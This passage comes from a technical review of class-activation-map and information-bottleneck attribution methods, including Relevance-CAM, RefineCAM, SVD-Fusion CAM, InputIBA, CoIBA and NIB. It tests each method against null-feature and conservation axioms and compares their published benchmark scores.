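Lee and colleagues gave up on gradients because they shatter in intermediate layers. Relevance-CAM takes its weights from LRP instead. If $R^{c,k}_{ab}$ is the share of the class score that LRP gives to channel $k$ at cell $(a,b)$, the map is

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{a,b} R^{c,k}_{ab}\Big) A^k_{ij}.$$

The abstract reports better recognition and localisation scores than other CAM methods "in layers of any depth", but the formula does not restore either of the main axioms for cells.

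The earlier two-cell example shows why. The head uses only cell 1, and the activations are 3 and 1. LRP correctly assigns a relevance of 3 to cell 1 and 0 to cell 2. Relevance-CAM adds these into one weight of 3 and multiplies both activations by it, which gives 9 and 3. The unused cell again gets a quarter of the map's total, and that total is 12 instead of 3 because the LRP scores already include the activations.

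In a ReLU network without biases, the simplest LRP rule gives each unit a relevance equal to its gradient times its activation. Each channel's weight is then XGrad-CAM's weight multiplied by the channel's total activation, which mainly adds emphasis to strongly active channels. Other LRP rules depart further from the gradient and can reduce noise and separate classes better, which may well explain the good results in shallow layers.

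Score-CAM also avoids gradients, by masking the image with each channel in turn, but Lee and colleagues report that it is usually more than 500 times slower than Relevance-CAM.

### Integrated gradients on hidden features

Hamilton and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, proposed a more thorough repair. Their method applies Integrated Gradients to the target layer, along a straight line from baseline activations $B$ to the actual activations $A$:

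$$a_{ij} = \sum_k \big(A^k_{ij} - B^k_{ij}\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big(B + t\,(A - B)\Big)\, dt.$$

At every layer, the values sum to the difference between the class score at $A$ and at $B$. Unused cells get zero, including the null cell that HiResCAM gave a value of 2 in the example. If only one cell differs from the baseline, it gets the whole change in output.

Null cells that interact with others can still receive heat. The earlier two-patch function, in which Integrated Gradients gave a null patch $-\tfrac{2}{3}$, is an example if the patches are replaced with cells. Shapley values would satisfy the stricter axiom too, and Hamilton and colleagues offer a version that estimates them by switching random sets of cells on and off. Good estimates are much harder to get in early layers, which have far more cells.

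Conservation holds for any baseline, but the map depends on the user's choice. Grad-CAM implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. Hamilton and colleagues' experiments used the features of a blurred copy of the image, which are closer to what the head normally receives.

Those experiments concerned image search, where a network scores the similarity of two pictures. On a ResNet-50, the sum of the map differed from the actual change in similarity by an average of 14.9 for Grad-CAM and 0.03 for integrated gradients.

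The first number, 14.9, is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it appears. These networks average their features over the grid before comparing them, so the gradient is the same at every cell and Grad-CAM's averaging does not change it. Similarity is a cosine, which can change by at most 2 and does not depend on the scale of the features. Grad-CAM's plain weighted sum should therefore total about zero. Most of the 14.9 must come from something else, such as the scale on which the software returned the map.

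Integrated gradients gave a modest practical gain over Grad-CAM. Blurring the 30 per cent of pixels highlighted most strongly lowered the similarity by 0.11 with integrated gradients and 0.08 with Grad-CAM. On a second collection of photographs, the drop was 0.07 for both. The integrated-gradients method needs around a hundred network evaluations, and the tests covered only deep feature maps.

### When the path runs through the image

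There is another way to integrate gradients for hidden units. Instead of moving the activations directly, one can brighten the image gradually from black and follow each hidden unit as it responds. If $H_j(t)$ is the activation of unit $j$ at step $t$ and $G$ is the head, the unit's conductance is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\, \frac{dH_j}{dt}\, dt.$$

Conductance also conserves the score, because the contributions along any path add up to the total change in the score. But Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall as the image brightens, which removes some of the usual guarantees.

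Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. The theorem they relied on covers only paths along which no input reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that paths with reversals satisfy the same axioms, so the axioms do not single out the intended methods. They restored the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving any input towards its final value never lowers the output.

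Conductance can assign nonzero values to null units, as a small head shows. Let $G = h_1 h_2$. As the image brightens, $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1, then $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and finally $h_1$ falls back to 0. The output ends at 0 and stays there if either unit is removed, so both units are null, but conductance gives $h_1$ a value of −1 and $h_2$ a value of 1. Integrating along a straight line between the first and last hidden activations keeps $h_1$ at 0 and gives both units zero. The straight line is therefore the safer choice for heat maps at inner layers.

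Neither version eliminates noise. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz continuous when a network contains ReLUs or max pooling. In that case, no fixed multiple of the change in the input bounds the change in the attributions.

Conductance connects hidden units to pixels without upsampling, and it can be split by both pixel and unit. Summing the parts over units gives a pixel's ordinary integrated gradient, and summing them over pixels gives a unit's conductance.

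Lundstrom and colleagues also tested conductance at an early layer, the end of stage 1 in a ResNet-152. They ranked the filters by average conductance and set them to zero one group at a time. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-ranked filters, and fell more slowly than with random removal when they started with the lowest. This is evidence from below the final layer, but it concerns the importance of filters across many images, not of cells in one heat map.

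*Integrated Grad-CAM* follows the image path too, with a different formula. Write $A^k_{ij}(t)$ for the activation when the image has reached fraction $t$ of its full brightness. The map is

$$M^c_{ij} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big[\sum_{a,b} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big] \big(A^k_{ij}(t) - A^k_{ij}(0)\big)\Big)\, dt.$$

This formula was meant to repair Sensitivity(a), and it often does. For the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at $x = 2$, Grad-CAM gives zero there and this formula gives 0.25, but the correct contribution is 1. The formula multiplies each gradient by the whole change so far instead of the change in that step, so even for $f = x$ it returns only half of the output. It also sums gradients over the grid, so an unused cell can still get heat, and the ReLU at every step discards negative evidence. Although the formula resembles Integrated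 Gradients, it does not satisfy conservation.

The published tests used only the last convolutional layer. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the share of heat on the object rose from 60.08 to 60.41 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 55.44 to 55.94 per cent for VGG-16. With 20 steps, the method took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 milliseconds for Grad-CAM.

### RefineCAM multiplies the maps

The work of 2026 looks for detail and class information in different layers. Domeniconi and colleagues published RefineCAM in May. It takes any CAM method, computes a map at a shallow layer $l$ and at every deeper layer in a chosen list, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

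$$L^c_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}.$$

RefineCAM highlights a pixel only if every layer's map highlights it. The final layer's map filters out noise and irrelevant edges from the shallow map. If any deeper map omits an important region, RefineCAM cannot recover it.

Multiplying the maps distorts the amounts they assign to each region. If one region has the value 1 in four maps and another has 0.5 in all four, the refined map gives them 1 and 0.06. The refined map loses conservation and ablation sensitivity, even if the underlying method satisfied them. The formula guarantees zero heat for a null feature only if one of the maps already gives it zero.

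Domeniconi and colleagues evaluated the method with their own score, ARCC, which combines three measurements. The first removes pixels in order of heat and records the effect on the network. The second checks whether the map stays similar when they recompute it on the image masked by that map. The third gives higher scores to maps that highlight less of the image. The table gives the average scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with each basic method applied at the network's shallowest stage.

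| Method | ResNet18, alone | ResNet18, refined | Swin-Tiny, alone | Swin-Tiny, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Across four networks, refinement raised the score in 13 of 20 cases. Most of the failures were on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on every network.

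Part of the improvement comes from contrast alone, because multiplying maps exaggerates differences, which raises ARCC. In one example, Domeniconi and colleagues reduced the contrast of a Grad-CAM++ map without changing the order of its pixels, and its ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. When they replaced the product of the maps with the geometric mean, which ranks the pixels identically, the score for refined Layer-CAM was 0.70 instead of 0.74. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, the same method at the final layer without refinement.

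The same effect would complicate a null-feature test. In Khakzar and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM++ had its best null-feature score, 0.453, at stage 4. If the score is the ratio of the null patch's heat to the contributing patch's, and the heat were even within each patch, multiplying the maps from all four stages would lower the score to 0.28. Raising the stage 4 map alone to the fourth power would lower it further, to 0.04, without adding any information.

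### SVD-Fusion CAM adds them

SVD-Fusion CAM, from November 2026, first changes the weights within a layer. Arrange the gradients in a matrix $\mathbf{G}$ with one row per cell and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of patterns,

$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^{\top},$$

in which $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a map over the grid, $\mathbf{v}_i$ a set of channel weights and $\sigma_i$ the strength of the pattern. The method keeps the strongest few patterns, multiplies the result by the activations, adds up the channels and applies a ReLU. Keeping all the patterns gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM instead assumes a single pattern that is uniform over the grid.

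Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues proved that, for a given number of patterns, this choice minimises an upper bound on the error in predicting how the class score responds to small changes in the activations. Grad-CAM's bound is never lower than the bound for the strongest pattern alone. But HiResCAM has no such error, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the shortened version to it. The argument for dropping patterns is that the maps localise better.

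SVD-Fusion CAM gives unused cells zero heat at any single layer, as HiResCAM does, because an unused cell's row in $\mathbf{G}$ is zero, which makes every $\mathbf{u}_i$ zero at that cell. But it can also give zero heat to cells that affect the class score. Suppose the score is the activation of channel 2 at cell 2 plus twice the activation of channel 1 at cell 1. The strongest pattern contains only cell 1, so keeping only that pattern gives cell 2 zero heat.

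On real images, this loss is substantial. The strongest pattern held 30 to 35 per cent of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squares), and the five strongest together held 63 to 69 per cent. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used one pattern for photographs and three for brain scans.

The multi-scale version rescales the maps from two layers, enlarges them and takes a weighted average. For photographs, it combines a 28 × 28 grid, the same resolution as a ResNet's stage 2, with the final 7 × 7 grid. Averaging weakens heat that the shallow map wrongly puts on a null region but doesn't remove it. RefineCAM multiplies the maps, so it would remove that heat if the deep map were zero there.

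The benefit of a second layer depended on how the method weighted the cells. On the brain scans, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 25.8 per cent of cases with the deepest layer alone and 43.3 per cent with both layers. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied the same fusion to a method with one weight per channel, the figure fell from 20.5 to 18.7 per cent. This supports the view that shallow layers contain useful information about location, which averaging the gradients destroys.

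The gain was also larger for smaller targets. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4 per cent of the scan on average, less than one cell of the deepest 8 × 8 grid, and adding the finer layer raised the hit rate from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent. In photographs where the object covered more than a third of the picture, the gain was one percentage point. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest adding a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells of the final grid. This rule is based on where the map's peak can fall and does not address whether the map is correct.

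### Deletion and insertion scores

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also removed pixels in order of their heatmap values (deletion), or restored them in that order (insertion), and averaged the class probability over the steps. A good map should score low on deletion and high on insertion. Each column covers 180 images.

| Method | Scans, deletion | Scans, insertion | Photographs, deletion | Photographs, insertion |
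|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 |

HiResCAM was best in three of the four columns, although its lead over the two-layer version for insertion on photographs was not statistically significant. Adding a second layer greatly improved localisation but brought no comparable gain in insertion or deletion. On scans, the second layer made deletion clearly worse and left insertion almost unchanged.

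Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the poor deletion score to the test itself, because a brain scan with scattered holes is unlike anything the network saw in training. The same objection applies to insertion, where the two-layer version does well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) found that both tests suffer from this mismatch with the training data and can rank methods differently on the same image. Instead of blanking out pixels, they made tiny adversarial changes to the image. Among 16 methods, their test favoured SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient at the input over noisy copies of the image.

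The brain-scan network is an EfficientNet, which ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so one would expect Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to give the same map. They differ in the single-layer results because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explained the output of the last convolution before the activation function was applied. If they had explained the layer one step later, directly before the pooling, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the single-layer SVD map would all coincide. Much of the difference between the methods at the deepest layer therefore comes from how they handle the activation function.

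The test with random classifier weights did not clearly distinguish the two versions of SVD-Fusion CAM either. The correlation was 0.280 with two layers and 0.307 with one, both close to HiResCAM's 0.265. When earlier layers were also randomised, the results varied so much between random draws that the researchers reached no conclusion about fusion. A low correlation shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it does so correctly.

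### Which variants have faced null features

Localisation, deletion and weight-randomisation tests do not show whether a map gives heat to features that have no effect on the model's output. The main evidence at earlier layers comes from the grid test of Rao and colleagues. It includes HiResCAM under the name input times gradient, which is the same calculation when applied at a hidden layer. Integrated Gradients at a hidden layer, with a particular baseline, is likewise the method that Hamilton and colleagues proposed.

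| Variant | Zero for unused cells at any layer | Conservation at any layer | Null-feature test below the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Yes | No, omits biases | Grid test |
| Layer-CAM | Yes | No, omits negative gradients | Grid test |
| Integrated gradients on hidden features | Yes | Yes, relative to a baseline | Grid test |
| Relevance-CAM | No | No | None |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | No | No | None |
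| RefineCAM | Depends on the basic method | No | None |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | Yes, before upsampling | No | None |

All three variants with a grid result did well, but the network doesn't use the disconnected photographs in that test, so their zero gradient is enough to keep them out of the explanation. Khakzar and colleagues' generated patches are a harder test because the network does respond to them. None of the seven variants in the table has been tested on such patches below the final layer.

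Domeniconi and colleagues built images that could support a similar test, with coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds that carried no information about the shape. They trained networks to about 99 per cent accuracy on these images, then ran Layer-CAM and four other CAM methods, but not RefineCAM, at the shallowest stage. They used the results only to judge which evaluation scores to trust.

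## Moving the bottleneck to the input or across layers

The newest Grad-CAM variants merge maps from several layers, and several successors to IBA also try to avoid relying on a single layer. Zhang and colleagues designed InputIBA to avoid both IBA's overestimates in early layers and the blurry maps from late ones. It uses a deep layer to guide a bottleneck on the pixels. Later methods put bottlenecks in many layers at once or remove the noise altogether.

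### InputIBA step by step

1. Run ordinary IBA at a deep layer. The resulting mask and its noise define a distribution of noisy activations, $Z^*$.
2. Find a pixel mask $\lambda_G$ and pixel noise that produce the same distribution at that layer. A small discriminator network tries to tell the activations of the noisy image from 200 samples of $Z^*$, while the mask and the noise adapt until it can't.
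3. Put a second bottleneck, with mask $\Lambda$, on the pixels. Over 60 iterations, minimise the cross-entropy plus an information cost that depends on $\lambda_G$. The final $\Lambda$ is the heat map.

In step 2, InputIBA searches for pixels that reproduce a cell's activation. This search replaces upsampling, which assumes that the activation came from the pixels beneath the cell.

The mask from step 2 acts as a prior for step 3. Let $r$ be the standardised value of a pixel. Its cost in nats simplifies to

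$$-\ln q + \frac{q^2 + (1-q)^2 r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{1-\Lambda}{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}.$$

If step 2 discarded the pixel ($\lambda_G = 0$), then $q = 1-\Lambda$ and the formula is IBA's usual cost. If step 2 kept it completely ($\lambda_G = 1$), the cost is zero. For an average pixel ($r = 0$) with $\Lambda = 0.5$:

| $\lambda_G$ from step 2 | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 |
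| 0.5 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 |

### What the prior does to IBA's guarantees

IBA's average cost is an upper bound on the mutual information because it compares every image with the same noise distribution. InputIBA's comparison distribution contains the image's own pixels, so the bound no longer holds. At $\lambda_G = 1$, the cost is zero even though half of the pixel's signal passes through.

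The guarantee about zeros survives, since a pixel with $\Lambda = 0$ becomes pure noise, and it now covers pixels instead of cells.

Sensitivity(b) also holds at the exact optimum, as it does for IBA, because the penalty still rises with $\Lambda$ whenever $\lambda_G$ is below 1. But errors from the deep layer can carry over to pixels that matter slightly. If IBA wrongly keeps a cell in step 1, keeping the pixels that drive it adds almost no penalty in step 3, so the optimiser gains little by discarding them.

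InputIBA therefore still depends on a target layer. Zhang and colleagues used conv4_1 of VGG-16, IBA's default, although they consider IBA more accurate at deeper layers. Their appendix shows example maps for different values of $\beta$ and numbers of steps, but not for different layers.

The method also still treats the elements of the bottleneck as independent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a better approximation would drop this assumption. It is especially unrealistic at the input, where neighbouring pixels are usually very similar. The prior makes the penalty small for the pixels selected in step 2, but the method still penalises the others as much as if each carried separate information.

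Zhang and colleagues also justify using the cross-entropy with a theorem that, in a small neighbourhood of one image, the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also maximises the mutual information between the bottleneck and the label. However, the proof assumes that every image in the neighbourhood has the same label. A constant label carries no information, so the mutual information is zero for every mask, and the theorem is true but gives no reason to prefer one mask to another.

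### How InputIBA performs

The localisation test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose bounding box covered less than a third of the image. The effective heat ratio divides the heat inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, and averages the result over many thresholds. Unlike IBA's original box test, it penalises weak heat outside the box. The insertion and deletion tests used 2,000 images.

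| Method | Heat ratio (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

InputIBA halved IBA's deletion score but did not improve insertion, where the two methods differed by less than the standard error. The localisation ranking is a poor guide to whether a method satisfies the axioms. Guided Backpropagation tied for second on localisation, but it assigned much more attribution to null patches than IBA or Grad-CAM did in Khakzar and colleagues' test, which did not include InputIBA.

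Sensitivity-n repeatedly hides $n$ random pixels and correlates the change in the output with the total heat on those pixels. InputIBA had the highest correlation when $n$ was above about 100. In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR10 images and retrained the network. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA, but the gap disappeared when InputIBA's maps were smoothed too.

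InputIBA also works on networks whose layers don't correspond spatially to the input. On a four-layer recurrent network for film reviews, IBA at a hidden layer gave high scores to every word of an example, while InputIBA highlighted a few relevant ones. InputIBA's main drawback is that it is slow, taking 24 seconds per image for VGG-16 on a high-end graphics card.

### CoIBA: one mask for many layers

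*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* starts from the observation that IBA maps differ between layers. For a photograph of a cannon, layer 2 highlighted the barrel, layer 5 the top of the wheels and layer 8 the bottom. Each layer had the best insertion or deletion score for a fairly similar share of images. This could mean that different images need different layers, but small random differences between equally good layers would produce the same pattern.

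Averaging separate IBA maps improved the scores only for images that the network classified confidently. The proposed method, CoIBA, instead inserts bottlenecks into a whole range of layers and optimises them together. For layer $l$,

$$Z_l = \lambda R'_l + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon_l,$$

where $R'_l$ is the activation computed from the noisy output of the previous bottleneck. The mask $\lambda$ has one value per image patch, which all channels and all bottlenecks share. CoIBA minimises the cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the information passing through the first bottleneck, then combines the information from all the layers into a map.

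Penalising only the first bottleneck avoids having to choose a separate $\beta$ for each layer. The justification is that the first bottleneck should pass at least as much information as the average over all of them, but this does not always hold. For one normally distributed activation and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first bottleneck passes 0.35 nats. If the next layer copies the noisy result into three channels, the second bottleneck passes 0.46 nats about its own input, which raises the average to 0.40.

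The extra information is about the noise that the first bottleneck added. A later bottleneck can never reveal more about the original activations than the first one does, and this weaker claim is enough to make the penalty reasonable. However, CoIBA estimates the penalty with IBA's usual approximation at the earliest layer in the range, where IBA's critics expect the approximation to be least accurate.

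CoIBA is claimed to guarantee that discarded activations are unnecessary in every targeted layer. As with IBA, this holds only if the prediction stays the same, which depends heavily on $\beta$. In the CoIBA supplement, 98.8 per cent of the images that a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, had classified correctly kept the right class at $\beta = 1$, but only 15.2 per cent did at $\beta = 10$. The supplement's discussion defends choosing $\beta = 1$, but its list of settings gives $\beta = 10$.

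The guarantee also applies to patch positions inside the network. CoIBA's default range starts at layer 4, after earlier layers have mixed information between patches. Because the mask is shared, a position that matters in one layer stays open in all of them, including layers where it may be null.

### CoIBA's results and its remaining choice of layers

CoIBA had the best insertion and deletion scores in all 13 tested combinations of network and image collection. On one network, tested with artistic renderings of ImageNet categories, it scored 59.97 for insertion and 9.29 for deletion, compared with 54.73 and 11.36 for IBA. Localisation was less consistent, as the effective heat ratio fell from 0.297 to 0.248 on ViT-B but rose from 0.235 to 0.269 on DeiT-B, a similar transformer with different training.

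The FunnyBirds test comes closest to testing the axioms. CoIBA, a variant of IBA, did much better than IBA there at assigning body parts to the right class, but scored slightly lower at ignoring irrelevant parts (91.3 against 91.8). The shared mask therefore improved class sensitivity but not the handling of features that should get no heat. CoIBA takes almost no extra time, at 0.062 seconds per map instead of 0.060.

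CoIBA replaces the choice of one layer with the choice of a first and a last layer. The supplement reports insertion and deletion for several ranges. For images classified with at least 80 per cent confidence, the insertion score minus the deletion score was:

| Layers with a bottleneck | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 34.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 to 8 | 55.1 | 25.7 |
| 4 to 10 | 58.8 | 45.2 |
| 4 to 12 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
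| 2 to 12 | 58.4 | 48.6 |
| 8 to 12 | 50.3 | 47.0 |

The first and last layers of the range both affect the score, but by different amounts in the two networks. On ViT-B, starting at layer 8 instead of 4 lowers the score by 8.5 points, more than stopping at layer 8 does. On DeiT-B, starting at layer 8 lowers the score by only 3 points, while stopping at layer 8 roughly halves it. This is some evidence that including deep layers helps, at least on DeiT-B, although the longer ranges also contain more bottlenecks.

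### Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory

CLIP converts images and texts into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, which adapts IBA to such models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that M2IB's maps vary between runs because of the random noise, depend heavily on $\beta$ and cannot show negative evidence.

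Their replacement, NIB, multiplies all activations $z$ at the target layer by a single number $\lambda$ and adds noise, then lets the noise shrink to zero. There is nothing left to optimise. NIB moves $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and adds up how much each position contributes to the change in the match score $S$:

$$a_i = \sum_k z_{ik} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ik}}(\lambda z)\, d\lambda,$$

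where $i$ is the position and $k$ the channel. This is Integrated Gradients applied to hidden features with a baseline of zero, a special case of the method that Hamilton and colleagues proposed for image search. It therefore conserves the score at every layer, relative to the baseline, but can still give heat to null positions that interact with others.

Zhu and colleagues prove conservation and use it to derive Sensitivity(a). They also argue for implementation invariance, which holds here only if the activations at the target layer are taken as given.

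The information-theoretic part of the argument is weaker. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the upper bound on the information is the average of $\lambda^2 \lVert z \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, which decreases with $\lambda$. But as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the bound becomes infinite for every $\lambda$ above 0. NIB's noiseless bottleneck therefore blocks no information until $\lambda$ reaches exactly 0, because dividing the scaled activations by any larger $\lambda$ recovers the originals. Its maps are best understood as integrated gradients, and they do not measure information.

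### NIB's scores and their dependence on the layer

Zhu and colleagues tested NIB on CLIP with three collections of images and texts. Confidence drop measures how much the match score falls when only the highlighted parts remain, so lower is better. On the text side, NIB was far ahead of M2IB, with drops of 0.27 to 0.46 instead of 1.71 to 2.60. On the image side, the result depends on M2IB's $\beta$:

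| Image confidence drop | NIB | M2IB, main comparison | M2IB, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Flickr8k | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.25 |

The last column comes from the paper's appendix. With a smaller $\beta$, M2IB beats NIB on this measure in all three collections. But NIB has no such setting to tune, gives the same map every time, and ran more than twice as fast.

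NIB still needs a target layer, and the best one differs between images and text. On ImageNet, the confidence drops were:

| Target layer | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Zhu and colleagues chose layer 9 and described it as generally the best, which is true for text but not for images. Of the eight layers tested, it had the worst confidence drop on two image datasets and the second worst on ImageNet. Conservation holds at every layer, so it cannot explain these differences or help a user choose between layers.

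Reveal-IG, a more recent method introduced in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), has no target layer. It starts with pure noise at the pixels, gradually concentrates it around the image, and attributes the resulting change in the average class score to the pixels. Pixels that don't affect the network's output get zero, and the attributions sum to the change in the average score, though not exactly to the score of the clean image. On a ResNet-50, its Sensitivity-n correlation was 0.080, compared with 0.036 for the next best method, but the comparison did not include IBA or InputIBA. Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image and also treats the noise at each pixel as independent.

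### Choosing the layer by eye

Users of ordinary IBA often try several layers and keep the best. Moving the bottleneck to the pixels with InputIBA does not remove this choice. Sadafi and colleagues still had to pick a layer when setting up InputIBA, and chose the third convolutional layer of their leukaemia network for its "best signal". They later ran insertion, deletion and retraining tests to compare methods, but did not use them to compare layers. The results varied by dataset. In the retraining test, Grad-CAM did best on one collection of blood cells, and IBA and layer-wise relevance propagation did best on the other.

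Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, applied IBA to two networks that detect deepfakes, videos with digitally altered faces. Xception processes single frames, and a VGG11 processes motion between frames. They compared maps from several layers of each network and chose an early layer, block 4 in Xception and layer 9 in the VGG11, based on how clear the maps were and how well they highlighted subtle signs of manipulation.

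That criterion assumes the network relies on the signs people expect. If a detector relied on something else, such as the background, a correct map would look wrong and the researchers would reject the layer that produced it.

People comparing maps by eye can also see differences where there should be none. Two of the Xception options were a late convolution, conv3, and the batch normalisation right after it, bn3. Batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel. If IBA matches its noise to each unit, as in the original method, both positions should therefore give nearly the same map. Yet Solopova and colleagues judged that bn3 still captured relevant information and that conv3 had lost essential detail.

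They measured the chosen layers in more detail but gave no scores for the rejected ones. Eight people marked the suspicious regions in 27 fake videos. The map included the region most of them chose in 63 per cent of videos with Xception and 41 per cent with the VGG11. These percentages measure agreement with people, who may use different evidence from the network.

Another score was meant to measure consistency over time, and the VGG11 maps scored 0.86 on fake videos. But the formula as printed gives the average highlighted share of the frame, so a map covering everything would score a perfect 1. If the reported figures follow that formula, the VGG11 maps covered an average of 86 per cent of the frame. Two random maps of that size would score about 0.76 on the study's overlap measure, the same as the actual figure.

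### Why high scores do not settle it either

Choosing a layer by insertion, deletion or Sensitivity-n is more objective, but these tests can completely miss heat on null features. Suppose an image has four regions of equal size that add 5, 3, 0 and 0 to the class score. A correct map gives them these values. Another map gives them 6, 4, 1 and 1, which violates the null-feature axiom in both regions that add 0.

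Both maps rank the two important regions first, so insertion and deletion give them the same scores. The order of the null regions doesn't matter, because removing either has no effect. Sensitivity-n can't separate the maps either, because for a fixed number of hidden regions, the second map adds the same amount to every total, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

These tests penalise a map that ranks a null region above an important one. But they only compare layers with each other, so even the best-scoring layer may violate the axiom. The best layer can also change with the data. Jiang and colleagues used layer 9 of BERT, one of the three best layers on film reviews, for their main comparison. On the reviews, removing the 11 per cent of words that IBA ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients. On news articles, the drop was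 slightly smaller for IBA, at 0.029 compared with 0.036.

The two kinds of evidence diverge for IBA at its default layer in a ResNet-50, which is at stage 2. IBA did well there in the original box and tile tests, but in Khakzar and colleagues' experiment it gave null patches about 50 per cent more heat at stage 2 than at stage 3.
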